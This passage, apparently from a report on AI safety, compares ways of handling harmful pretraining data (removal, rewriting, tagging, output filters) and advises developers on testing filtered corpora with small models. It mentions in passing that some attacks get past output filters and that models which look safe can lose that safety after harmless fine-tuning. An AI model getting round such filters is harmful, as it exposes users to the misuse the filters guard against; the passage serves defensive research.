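| Rewriting | The same examples, plus people to compare rewritten pages with the originals | Most of the facts, in a language model's wording and with its mistakes |
| Output filter | Labelled requests and answers, with new ones as users change their behaviour | Everything |

A language model can supply many of these labels, with people checking a sample. Whether a person or a model does the labelling, the effect of a mistake depends on how the label is used. If a classifier wrongly flags a history of a massacre, removal deletes it and rewriting replaces it. Tagging keeps it, but the model trained on it learns to associate the subject with danger and may avoid it when guided decoding is on. With an output filter, a wrong flag blocks one answer, and the developer can correct the classifier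 without retraining the model.

For a model that people can use only through the developer's own service, the experiments by Welbl and colleagues favoured an output filter, perhaps with mild filtering of the training text. Bengio and colleagues describe output filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although the filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

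Developers who release weights can reasonably start by removing explicit pornography, because classifiers find it fairly reliably. The results support keeping discussion of hate and violence, adding refusals and explanations, and rewriting only pages that mix abuse with useful information. Tags are worth adding if most users will run the model with guided decoding.

These choices rest on experiments with small models, partly because larger ones cost so much to train. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research on pretraining data as expensive, slow and prone to error. A developer can reduce the cost by first training small models on each version of the corpus. The developer should then give each model the same post-training and a round of harmless fine-tuning before comparing them, because the models that Maini and colleagues trained looked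 almost equally safe until they were fine-tuned on maths.
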